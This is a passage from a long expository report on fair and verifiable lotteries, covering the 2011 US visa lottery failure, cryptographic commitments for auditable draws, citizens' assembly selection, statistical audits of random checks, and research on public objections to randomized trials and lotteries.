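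A child automatically joins the waiting list of every school she ranked above the one that made her an offer, and NYC Public Schools says she gets a new number for each list, which gives unlucky children another chance. But in July 2022, the city confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools, as parents had suspected after comparing their positions. Some children who already had good places received several more offers, while others with no place were stuck near the bottom of every list. Some families had also relied on the false explanation of the draw when they used one of their 12 choices on a popular school just to get a good position on its waiting list.

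Coordinating the draws can improve on both systems. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four schools that have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both want school A most, while students 3 and 4 both want school B. The second choice of students 1 and 3 is school C, and that of students 2 and 4 is school D. With an ordinary lottery, each student has a 50% chance of her first choice, 37.5% of her second and 12.5% of her third. A coin toss could instead decide between two complete sets of placements, one giving students 1 and 4 their first choices and the other giving students 2 and 3 theirs. The two students who lose the toss never compete for the same second choice, so everyone has a 50% chance of her first choice and a 50% chance of her second.

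Pursuing these gains has drawbacks. Finding good sets of placements is a hard computing problem for a large city, and Aziz and colleagues prove that no method can achieve all the possible gains of this kind while also making it safe for every family to list its true preferences. Rejections would also be harder to explain. Under the present system, the city could show Omar that Leo's number came before his, but with a coordinated draw it could say only that chance had picked one set of placements for the whole city and that he had done badly in it.

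## The cancelled US visa lottery of 2011, and how a random selection can be checked

New York families cannot confirm that the school match used the numbers the city's code produced. Applicants for US visas had much the same problem in 2011, when a programming error made the worldwide lottery close to first come, first served. They still noticed, because they could compare their application dates.

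The lottery was part of the diversity visa programme, which offered permanent residence to people from countries that had sent few immigrants to the United States. Congress allowed about 50,000 of these visas a year and required the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order". The department picked about 100,000 winners, because roughly half would not end up with a visa. Its rules set out three steps:

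1. Give each entry a number as it arrives, in a separate sequence for each region of the world.
2. Have a computer put each region's numbers in random order.
3. Select entries from the top of each region's list until the region has enough.

People could enter the 2012 programme online for 30 days from 5 October 2010. Almost 15 million did, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (*Smirnov v. Clinton*, D.C. Circuit, 2012). The trial court put the figure at more than 19 million, perhaps because it counted family members.

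### A program that skipped the random step

The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. The next day, a Ukrainian who had not won wrote on an immigration message board that all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October, and that the "random" selection looked very strange. On 5 May, the department closed the results page. By then, nearly two million people had looked up their results, and 22,316 had learned that they had won. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the department told them that the results were void because of a computer error, and that it would hold a new draw from the original entries.

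A new program was supposed to carry out the second step, but, as the D.C. Circuit put it, "it didn't randomize". It took the entries in the order the database had stored them, so 98% of the winners had entered in the first two days. The other 2% were also selected by storage order. When entries arrived very fast, the database sometimes left gaps on its hard drives and filled them later, so a few late entries were stored among the early ones.

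A fair draw would essentially never produce this result. Even if half of all entries had arrived in the first two days, about 50,000 of the 100,000 winners should have come from those days, give or take 158, but about 98,000 did. In this section, "give or take" means one standard deviation. About two thirds of fair draws land within one standard deviation of the expected number, and about 95% land within two.

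The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributed the failure to inadequate testing. For years, the department had used a commercial statistics package without trouble. In November 2010, managers in its consular technology office decided to replace the package and asked a contractor to write a new program. The contractor tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct. The faulty program passed both checks because it picked the right number of people from the right regions.

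Few of the people who might have caught the fault knew about the change. The office had its own independent testing team but did not involve it. The Visa Office learned of the new program only after it had failed, and the contractor that ran the old program was preparing to run it as usual. The managers had wanted to combine all the applicants' data partly because they wrongly thought the old system let people get visas without proper security checks, which consular officers did separately. The inspector general recommended that the department enforce its own software standards, put one directorate in charge of the programme, write a plan for the next lottery and review each lottery afterwards.

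The inspector general also found that the program had picked several members of the same families. In a fair draw, a given couple who entered separately would both win only about once in 22,000 times, but this program was more likely to pick relatives together if they had applied one after the other, because their entries were next to each other in the queue. Testing the program on invented entries and checking the winners' entry dates or surnames would have exposed the fault before it hurt anyone.

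As with the IRS's faulty program, a rerun would have picked the same people. The department was also somewhat lucky that applicants knew when they had applied and so could see the pattern. If the program had sorted entries by something applicants couldn't see, such as an internal file code, an equally serious fault might have looked random.

### What "random" meant in court

Some of the 22,316 had already quit their jobs, sold land, or married so that a partner could come too. Ilya Smirnov and other winners sued to make the department honour the first draw. They pointed out that dictionaries define "random" as having no definite aim or purpose. Nobody had planned to favour early applicants, so in their view the faulty list was random.

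In *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim that the selection had been random on 14 July 2011. The computer program had followed a definite, though unintended, rule that gave most applicants no chance. The court held that Congress had used "random" in its statistical sense, which requires an equal chance for everyone in the draw, and called this "the principle that accords legitimacy and fairness to any lottery". It also held that the law required a random process, so a list that merely looked haphazard was not enough. On that reasoning, an agency could not treat accidental disagreements between two models as a lottery.

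The department announced the results of the new draw the next day. Each of the 22,316 first winners had about a 0.67% chance of winning again, so only about 150 of them were likely to. Smirnov appealed, arguing among other things that the official account of the fault did not explain some of the winning dates. The appeal judges called this "little more than guesswork" and upheld the ruling in July 2012. They found that the department had been negligent at most, and that restoring the first winners would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

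This was hard on the first winners, but the court was right. The department had promised every applicant in a region an equal chance, whatever day they entered. The winners had also suggested adding the 22,000 to the new list, but that would have left more people competing for the same 50,000 visas.

### Sealing the draw in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why publishing the department's code would not have been enough to let the public check the draw. The software seems to have taken its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so each run would have given different winners and nobody could have reproduced the official list. The department also could not publish the names, because some applicants do not want others to know they applied, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the United States rewarded them for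 secret help.

Publishing the code also would not stop an official from rerunning the draw until a friend won. An honest official cannot prove afterwards that he didn't do this, unless the designers planned for it.

Kroll and colleagues propose a remedy based on cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a locked box that everyone can see but nobody can open without the key. The usual method runs a file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. If an agency publishes the string today and the file next year, anyone can check that the file is the original. The agency has to add a long random key to the file before hashing it, or outsiders could guess the contents. A four-digit seed has only 10,000 possible values,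 and a computer could try them all almost instantly.

Put together, their suggestions would give a lottery like this:

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Long before the draw, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret seed. | Changing the rule or the seed after seeing who has entered |
| 2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to the full list, in a fixed order. | Adding, removing or reordering entries to suit the random numbers |
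| 3. A public event produces a random number that nobody controls, and the program combines it with the secret seed. | Choosing a seed that favours someone, or predicting the winners |
| 4. The program draws the winners. | Running the draw again for a better result, since the fixed inputs allow only one |
| 5. The department proves that the sealed program, list and seed give the announced winners. | Announcing different winners from the ones the program picked |

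The third step is easiest to see with single digits. Suppose the department has sealed a 7, and a lottery machine then produces a 5. Adding them and keeping the last digit gives a seed of 2. Neither party could have aimed for 2, because the department sealed its digit before the draw and whoever ran the machine didn't know that digit. The result is random as long as one of the two digits is, so cheating would take both parties working together. The IRS had no such protection when it cut its audit samples using seeds it had not recorded beforehand.

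For the last step, the department could open all its commitments to a court or an auditor. It could also give the public a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the proof would show that the sealed program, run on the sealed list, produces the announced winners, without revealing who was on the list. Such proofs can take a lot of computing, which matters with 15 million entries.

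Simpler versions of this idea already exist, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes. RFC 3797, a published procedure for picking committee members, fixes the pool before the public random numbers exist. Some election officials check results by drawing a sample of ballots from a list they fixed beforehand, using a seed from dice rolled in public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a "beacon" that publishes new random numbers every few minutes, and its designers suggest this formula for audits:

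seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

Here S is a statement that the auditor publishes in advance, R is a later beacon number, and the bars mean joining the two. The 2026 paper adds receipts that people can check offline, and timestamps from independent parties so that people don't have to take an agency's word for when it made a commitment.

### What a sealed draw can still get wrong

Commitments would not have prevented the 2011 fault. The State Department would have sealed a program that didn't randomize, run it, and proved to everyone that it had run exactly that program. Kroll and colleagues recognise this, and want an oversight body to check that the code does what the law requires. An agency needs ordinary testing as well as commitments, because commitments protect mainly against cheating and not against mistakes.

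An insider could also add fake entries before the department seals the list. If one of them won, he could give the place to anyone he liked. Proving that every entry belongs to a real applicant is harder than proving that the draw was honest, and Kroll and colleagues point to methods from electronic voting as a way to do it. If a program hands out random numbers one by one, an official who can choose which file comes next can wait for a good number before processing a friend's, so the commitment must also include the order of the files.

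The department might also dislike the result and claim to have lost the key to its secret seed. A similar problem arises when several organisations each seal a number and reveal them in turn, because the last participant can work out the result before revealing anything. If refusing to reveal the number forces a new draw, the last participant can give a friend with a 1.2% chance of winning a second try, which raises the chance to about 2.4%. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes how RANDAO, a system for public digital ledgers, deals with this. Participants put down a deposit that they can lose by refusing, and a deliberately slow calculation keeps the last one from learning the result in time to exploit it. It would be hard to make a government agency forfeit a deposit, but if the agency refused to reveal its number, a court could presume that it was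 trying to change the result.

The public random number needs protection as well. An employee of the association that ran the American "Hot Lotto" game installed software on the machine that drew the numbers, used it to buy winning tickets, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Physical draws can fail even without cheating, as in the 1969 lottery for military service, which was biased between birth months. Some people distrust NIST's beacon because the National Security Agency had earlier weakened a random number standard that NIST published. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that someone who receives random numbers over the internet normally can't tell whether a physical device has just produced them or somebody prepared them in advance. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing several sources, so that an applicant who distrusts one can rely on another.

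### Drawing among numbered panels

Most applicants will never check a hash, so they would have to trust experts who had. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, however, have found a way to run a complicated selection so that anyone can follow it.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who discuss a public issue and make recommendations. The organisers invite thousands of people at random and then choose a panel from those who volunteer. The panel must meet quotas for features such as age and gender, so the volunteers can't all have the same chance of selection. If 150 men and 50 women volunteer for a panel of ten men and ten women, each man has a 6.7% chance and each woman 20%. With many overlapping quotas, only a computer can make the chances as equal as possible, and spectators can't see how it does so.

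In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) move the complicated part of the selection to before the draw. A computer prepares 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas. The organisers number them from 000 to 999 and publish the list, with code names for the volunteers. They then draw three lottery balls in public, one for each digit, and the panel with that number becomes the assembly. In the example above, each woman should be on about 200 of the panels and each man on about 67. A volunteer can work out her own chance by counting the panels that include her, then watch the draw. Organisers of an assembly in Michigan used a lottery of this kind in 2020.

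Rounding everyone's chances to fit 1,000 panels could make them less equal, but Flanigan and colleagues prove that no one's chance has to change by more than the panel's size divided by the number of panels. For a panel of 20, that is 2 percentage points, and drawing a fourth ball would cut it to 0.2 by allowing 10,000 panels. Losses were much smaller in 11 past selections by seven organisations, where their best method lowered the chance of the volunteer least likely to be chosen by at most 0.21 percentage points.

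The organisers still have some hidden influence through the list. Suppose Ana and Ben are on the same 200 panels. Each has a fair 20% chance of selection, but the assembly will include both or neither. An organiser could arrange the panels to keep two critics apart or to bring three allies together. Spectators could look for such patterns, but with 200 volunteers they would have 19,900 pairs to check. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that the fair selection algorithms now in wide use can produce such extreme links by accident, because they choose from only a few of the possible panels.

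Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. It is equivalent to drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel passes, which politicians found easy to understand. Drawing this way would take far too long, so de Azevedo and Gölz wrote a faster algorithm with the same odds, which worked for 78 of 86 real selections. But the volunteers' chances may be less equal unless the organisers set them separately. A public draw also needs a longer list of panels. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 panels, there is a 99% probability that everyone's chance on the list is within 2.5 percentage points of what it should be. This bound is cautious, but an error of 2.5 points would be large for someone whose chance should be 10%.

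Numbered lists suit a single large selection whose possible results can all be listed in advance. A city could number 1,000 complete sets of school placements, though families would find it hard to tell whether the sets were reasonable. A system that makes decisions every day and learns as it goes can't list its results beforehand, so an auditor has to rely on its records.

### What an exploring system should record

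Kroll and colleagues want any automated decision to meet four conditions: the agency applied the same rule to everyone, it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, someone else can reproduce the decision from the rule and the inputs, and nobody with an interest in the result controlled the random numbers. An agency that explores can meet these conditions only if it keeps the right records.

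Suppose a benefits office handles 20,000 claims a year. A model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an error, and staff check every claim that scores 0.8 or more. To find out what the model misses, the office also checks a random 5% of all claims, whatever their scores. For each claim, the computer takes the next random number between 0 and 1, and a number below 0.05 means a check. This is what the log might say about one claim:

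| Record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 | Load the same model and recalculate the score |
| Score | 0.31 | See that the model alone would not have led to a check |
| Selection probability | 5% | Compare it with the declared rule |
| Random number | 0.0274 | Regenerate it from the sealed seed and see that it is below 0.05 |
| Whether chance decided | Yes | Confirm that this follows from the random number |

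The office has to write all this down before it tells the claimant anything and before it knows what the check will find. It could also publish a hash of the log every evening. If someone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the published hash.

Together, these records let an auditor settle a single case. If someone with a score of 0.31 complains that a hostile official picked her, the auditor can recalculate the score, regenerate the random number and show that the rule led to the check. With only the result, the auditor could say only that one low-scoring claim in 20 is checked.

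The office also needs the selection probabilities to weight the results of its checks, as Adaptive Bin Sampling does with audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to compare versions of a service with a cheap score that may be biased. Without verified results, its procedure could not distinguish a better version from one whose score was too high, and it never identified the best option. Verifying the cases expected to be most informative cost about 10% less than verifying at a fixed rate, for the same accuracy.

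To check an adaptive system, an auditor would also need the earlier results that set each person's odds, as in the Jordan trial. Thompson sampling can choose an option without calculating the probability of choosing it, so the agency would have to calculate and store that probability separately. For a system that explores by optimistic scoring, the log should record the margin added for uncertainty instead of a random number.

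### Two tests on a year of claims

An auditor can also check the log as a whole. If n cases each have a chance p of random selection, the expected number of random selections is n × p, with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

The office should have made about 1,000 random checks on 20,000 claims at a 5% rate, with a standard deviation of 31. A total of 1,040 would be unremarkable. But if 1,180 checks are labelled random in the log, that is nearly six standard deviations too many, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million years of claims.

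The count is a warning, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Someone may have raised the rate to 5.9% without announcing it, the random numbers may be faulty, or staff may have labelled mistakes as exploration. The auditor can narrow this down by checking the random numbers. If only 1,010 claims have a number below 0.05, the generator is probably fine and 170 of the labels are false. If 1,180 do, the labels are consistent and the fault is in the numbers. If the numbers look normal but the program checked everyone below 0.059, someone changed the rule.

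The second test checks who was picked. Suppose that people born abroad make 20% of the claims. Since every claim has the same chance of a random check, about 200 of every 1,000 random checks should fall on this group, with a standard deviation of about 13. If the log shows 260, that is almost five standard deviations above the expected number, and a fair draw would produce a count that high less than once in 100,000 times.

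Regulators of slot machines use a similar test. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in the visa case, Mississippi requires gaming machines to pass a chi-squared test at the 95% level. The test squares each difference between the observed and expected numbers, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results:

(260 − 200)² / 200 + (740 − 800)² / 800 = 18 + 4.5 = 22.5

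With two categories, a lottery fails the chi-square test at the 5% level if its statistic is above 3.84. Running the same test on the winners' entry dates would have led the department to stop the visa lottery before posting the results.

The auditor should rule out innocent explanations before accusing anyone. The group may have made more than 20% of the claims that year, or the office may have declared a higher rate of random checks in some districts. When the odds differ between people, the expected number of people selected is the sum of their selection probabilities, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p), where p is each person's probability. If 100 jobseekers each had a 61% chance of cash and another 50 each had a 21% chance, the expected number receiving it is about 72, with a standard deviation of about 6. This method works even if the odds changed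 as results came in, provided that the log includes the odds used for each draw.

The random numbers should be tested separately. Of 20,000 numbers between 0 and 1, about 2,000 should fall in each tenth of the range, with a standard deviation of about 42. If far more numbers repeat than chance would produce, that reveals a fault like the one in the IRS's program, which reused part of its list.

### What the counts cannot show

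Statistical tests can't detect tampering that helps or harms only one person. If an official adds an enemy to a list of 1,000 people chosen for random checks, the total rises to 1,001. Only recalculating that person's case from sealed records would expose the tampering.

Small biases are also hard to find. If the true rate is 5.2% instead of 5%, the office will make about 1,040 random checks a year, which is well within the normal range. An auditor would need about 94,000 claims, or nearly five years of data, to have a four-in-five chance of noticing. If the draw picks people born abroad 21% of the time instead of 20%, the auditor would need about 12,700 random checks, which would take this office more than 12 years. Halving a bias makes the necessary sample about four times as large, so a clean result from a small agency is weak evidence that its draw is fair.

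Running many tests, by contrast, causes false alarms. An honest draw fails a test at the 95% level one time in 20. An auditor who tests 20 separate groups has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so she should choose her tests in advance or set a stricter limit. A journalist who looks for patterns after the results are out runs the same risk, although the pattern in the visa lottery was far too strong for this to matter.

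Staff could beat the tests most easily by labelling checks as random afterwards. Suppose a fault in the model led the office to check 60 people wrongly, and it later marks those checks as random. The total rises to 1,060, which is still within two standard deviations. The office could even keep the total at exactly 1,000 by also removing the label from 60 real random checks. Both changes would show up in the random numbers, because most of the 60 mistaken checks would have numbers above 0.05. But if the office could rewrite those numbers too, the log would be useless as evidence, so the office must seal the seed and publish the nightly hashes.

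A draw can follow its rule exactly and still use unjust odds. If an office's rule gave one poor district a 10% chance of a random check and everyone else 5%, every record would match the rule and the log would pass every test. Kroll and colleagues say that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. An auditor can, however, add up the recorded probabilities by district and publish them, so that residents of the poor district can ask why their chance of a check is twice as high.

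## Experiments on whether people object to lotteries and randomized trials

A draw can anger the people it affects even if it is honest and its records are perfect. Most research on what the public accepts is about randomized trials, and less is about lotteries. People seem to object to the two for different reasons.

### A badge, a poster and a trial

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people dislike a trial even when they would accept either policy it compares. Its 16 studies covered nine topics, including blood-pressure drugs, poverty relief and self-driving cars. Most of the 5,873 participants were members of the American public who answered online, and the rest worked for Geisinger, a large US health system.

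In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections from catheters by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

| The director's decision | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Print the precautions on every doctor's badge | 3.93 |
| Put up a poster in every room where doctors do the procedure | 4.35 |
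| Randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster | 2.74 |

Some participants also read that after a year the director would give all patients whichever method had the higher survival rate. In this and similar studies, the extra sentence barely changed how people rated the trial.

The gap between objections to a trial and objections to the policies it compared was usually smaller outside medicine. In a scenario about enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% objected to a trial comparing the two. A scenario about basic income showed no clear gap. Neither education nor scientific knowledge explained much of the variation, and Geisinger's clinicians disliked the medical trials about as much as the public did.

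Meyer and colleagues also sorted the comments participants wrote in four of the experiments. Of the people who read about a trial, 18% complained that nobody had asked patients for consent or informed them, and 24% objected to experimenting on people. Those who read about an untested policy for everyone almost never made either complaint, although the policy also exposed patients to unknown effects without asking them. About one participant in ten thought that experts already knew what worked, or should know. This belief makes an untested policy look better and a trial look worse, because running a trial means admitting uncertainty.

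In each of these experiments, at most 6% of the people who read about a trial complained about the use of chance. Another study tested the role of chance directly with a scenario about a walk-in clinic, where patients see whichever doctor is free and the doctors prescribe different blood-pressure drugs, so chance affects which drug a patient gets even without a trial. This scenario reduced the gap by about 30% in one sample, so most of the dislike must have come from something other than chance. In a second sample, the gap was much smaller and not quite statistically significant.

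### The average option or the least-liked one

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, ran six studies of company policies and reached the opposite conclusion. When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the policy.

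Simonsohn argues in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that people accept, for example, a trial in which some employees get €5 for going to the gym and others get nothing, because they don't mind employers paying staff to go. He says they dislike a trial of fines for not going because they dislike the fines themselves. On his account, Facebook's users were angry about a well-known experiment because the company had shown some of them sadder posts, and they would have been angrier if it had shown them to everyone.

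The two teams disagreed partly about what to compare a trial with. Suppose that two people rate policy A, policy B and a trial of the two:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Average of A and B | Least-liked policy | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each person gave the trial a 3, the same rating she gave the policy she likes less, perhaps because the trial would impose that policy on half the participants. The trial's average is therefore lower than each policy's average of 4, which could be mistaken for a dislike of experiments. If both people had given the trial a 2, they would be objecting to something beyond the policies in it. If one had given it a 3 and the other a 4, its average would be below the policies' average but above the average for the least-liked policies, and the two tests would give different results.

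Meyer and colleagues had compared the trial's rating with the average rating of the policies. They couldn't compare it with the rating of each person's least-liked policy, because each participant had rated only one decision. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, estimated the least-liked policy's average rating for seven of the nine topics. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair ratings from the original data. The trials averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so there was no aversion to the trials by this comparison.

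The effect persisted in the other two scenarios, the hospital checklist and the blood-pressure drugs, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought those were badly designed. Only people who read about the checklist trial learned that the director knew of two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient for no stated reason. In the drug scenario, only the trial made the doctor seem unsure how to treat his patients, and he might also have been breaking the law. Meyer's team denied that their original analysis had a problem and said their critics had reached a different conclusion by combining new data with old.

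Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, collected the data both camps needed by asking 1,955 people to rate policy A, policy B and the trial side by side.

| Scenario | Average policy | Least-liked policy | Trial | Ranked the trial best | Ranked the trial worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
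| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the trial's rating was lower than even the least-liked policy's. This test is demanding because people's ratings are partly noise, so the lower of two ratings tends to be too low. The critics had preferred two of these four scenarios, genetic testing and retirement plans. For self-driving cars, the result depends on which test is used, as in the example with two people.

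In the walk-in clinic scenario, most people ranked the drug trial as the best of the three options, yet it had the lowest average rating. This can happen if a minority dislikes a trial intensely, and 27% of participants rated this one as inappropriate while accepting both drugs. An agency could cite the same survey as evidence either that most people want a trial or that people object to it. If the agency expects complaints, the size of the minority that objects probably matters more than the average rating.

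### Whether the effect generalizes

Mažar (2023) challenged the finding again in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. She and two colleagues at Aarhus University ran seven studies with medical scenarios. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they repeated one of the original studies exactly and got the same result. In the other six, they changed the wording, offered more ways to respond, and recruited people from several Western countries. None of these six showed a general aversion to experiments.

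Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six studies had changed too many things at once to show which change removed the effect. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, on six measures instead of one, and read about actions in the past tense. Some of the six measures still showed the effect, and the long descriptions may also have led people to answer carelessly.

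The effect is real in the original kind of survey, since even the critics reproduced it, but it depends on details that nobody has yet identified. An agency therefore can't assume that the public will object to its trial because people objected to one on a different subject.

Whether people object to a randomized trial depends partly on what it tests. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public between August 2020 and February 2021. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of people rated the trial below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. People were averse to trials of mask rules, safety checklists, and ways to position patients on ventilators. They showed no clear aversion to trials of COVID-19 drugs, vaccines, or plans for reopening schools.

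One explanation is that few people could believe experts already knew how to treat a new disease. If so, exploration should be easier to defend when uncertainty is obvious, as it was at the Greek border in 2020, than when an agency admits to doubts about a programme it has run for years. But this explanation doesn't fit all the results, since people had little reason to think experts already knew the best mask rules either.

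### Choosing for 200 real households

Rating a trial as inappropriate differs from voting against it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied the difference using a German programme that gives low-income households vouchers to replace inefficient fridges. Officials wanted more households to use the vouchers, and the two new ideas for persuading them were a letter that emphasised what a household would lose by not taking part and a reminder fixed inside the old fridge.

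In the first study, people considered a hypothetical version of this decision. Some said which option was morally most appropriate, some which one a policymaker should choose, and some which one they would choose themselves. In the second study, 500 other members of the public made the decision for 200 real households. They could send every household the letter, give every household the reminder, choose between the two at random for each household, or leave things as they were. The researchers would then draw one participant's choice and carry it out. In the third study, 75 people who worked in municipal welfare offices or for the charity that ran the programme faced the same choice.

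| Question | Who answered | Share choosing the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is morally most appropriate? | Public | 39% |
| Which should a policymaker choose? | Public | 69% |
| Which would you choose? | Public | About 63% |
| Which do you choose for 200 real households? | Public | 72% |
| Which do you choose for 200 real households? | Welfare officials and charity staff | 67% |

Changing the question produced most of the increase. The difference between the hypothetical choices and the real one was small enough to be due to chance. Chlond and colleagues conclude that people weigh their moral doubts against what they could learn, and that moral ratings alone make the public look more hostile to trials than it is.

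There is good evidence that many people will choose a trial. In the moral question, 39% chose the trial as the most appropriate option, 53% chose the letter and 8% chose the reminder. This doesn't show that the other 61% disapproved of a trial, because someone who thinks sending everyone the letter is most appropriate may have no objection to one. Some of the gap between people's moral judgments and their choices may come from people who found several options acceptable.

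Unlike ordinary citizens, the participants also had a financial reason to choose a trial. Some of them would later be invited to predict how many households replaced their fridges under each approach, and they could earn money for accurate predictions. But raising the chance of an invitation from 10% to 90% had no clear effect on their choices, so money was probably not their main reason.

The households had no say in the decision. Choosing between a letter and a reminder for somebody else's household is also much easier than accepting a trial in which you might get less money or worse treatment. In the hypothetical scenarios, the share of people who called a trial the most appropriate option ranged from 46% for poverty relief to 8% for genetic testing. Across all questions, support for trials was higher on topics that people found less morally charged and lower where they thought the policies'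 effects were already known.

### Officials who get bad news

Officials may have their own reasons for avoiding trials. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2026) describe their earlier study, in which they showed American policymakers and members of the public the results of a large trial of a common policy, an incentive for families to open college savings accounts. The incentive had not worked, and the policymakers had been too optimistic about it. They revised their views after seeing the results but also became less interested in running further experiments.

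Public support for policy experiments, by contrast, was high and stayed high after the disappointing result, but people lost some trust in the institutions involved, especially in their competence and integrity. Explaining why unexpected findings are useful restored part of this trust. The officials therefore had some reason to worry about a trial, since a disappointing result could reduce trust even though the public supported testing.

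Briscese and List have planned a follow-up with 100 to 300 people who run state savings programmes in the United States. Some participants will see that letters about co-workers' saving habits had no effect, some will also read why the study is reliable, and a control group will see no results. If the extra information restores their interest in experiments, they had probably doubted the study, but otherwise they may dislike tests that can embarrass them. Each participant will also divide 100 lottery tickets between free help from university researchers to evaluate a programme and a $1,000 donation to charity. One ticket drawn at random will decide which prize the winner gets. Briscese and List have apparently not published results yet.

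Politicians' beliefs about the public can stop a trial even if those beliefs are wrong. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce an uncertain programme on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers could study it. Politicians wanted to show that they were acting, and they worried that the public would not accept randomization.

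### Coin tosses, queues and waiting lists

Objections to lotteries are more directly about chance. In *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen asked people about dilemmas in which no argument clearly favoured either side. Participants often agreed that a coin toss would be fair but thought it was the wrong way to decide. They objected most in matters of life and death, even when they agreed that the two people at risk should have the same chance of being saved.

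Keren and Teigen suggest that tossing a coin conflicts with the idea that a responsible person decides by giving reasons. People also disliked using an actual coin more than the general principle of choosing at random, but they were more willing to accept a coin toss when it could prevent favouritism. So even if an agency convinces people that a draw is fair, they may still think an official should have looked harder for a reason to choose one person over another.

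This suggests when people will prefer to rank applicants by need. If one patient is clearly more ill than another, that is an obvious reason to treat her first, and a coin toss ignores it. Jain and colleagues make a moral case for a lottery among people with similar claims, and that case should also be easier for the public to accept. However, an applicant who would benefit from a small difference in need may see it as a good enough reason to be put first.

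People may also object to a lottery because they distrust whoever runs the draw. Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, notes that lotteries for affordable housing sometimes lead people to suspect corruption or faked draws and to call for first-come, first-served waiting lists. The Canadian resort of Whistler has used both lotteries and points systems, but chose a waiting list partly because people saw it as fair. These are passing remarks in a theoretical paper, so they show that the complaint exists but not how common it is.

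A waiting list can be unfair to people in need, even though each applicant has a position and anyone refused can be told that others applied first. Tokarski points out that delay harms people with greater needs more, since a patient with an untreated injury suffers more from a month's wait than one who wants a routine check-up. Standing in a queue outside the office is about the same burden for both, though it favours people with free time. A list can also favour those who hear about a programme first, which was one reason the Pittsburgh hospitals preferred a lottery for their scarce COVID-19 drug.

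If people choose waiting lists mainly because they suspect that draws are rigged, drawing numbered balls in public might persuade some of them to accept a lottery, but it won't if they think that chance is an irresponsible way to decide. A single experiment comparing an ordinary lottery, a lottery that applicants can check and a waiting list would help to separate the two objections, but nobody seems to have run one.

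### Asking people who lost

Almost all of these studies ask people about decisions that don't affect them. Famous controversies are also poor evidence of how affected people feel because, as Meyer and colleagues note, only people who feel strongly tend to comment in public. For example, the lawsuit by winners of the cancelled US visa lottery reveals little about how the millions of losing applicants felt.

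Some of the best evidence from actual applicants comes from New Zealand, where the Health Research Council awards some grants by partial lottery. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for these grants between 2013 and 2019. Of the 126 who answered, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award them and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, only 40% favoured using a lottery and 37% opposed it. Several applicants said they supported a lottery if the funder first removed ineligible proposals and funded outstanding ones, so that the remaining proposals were truly equal.

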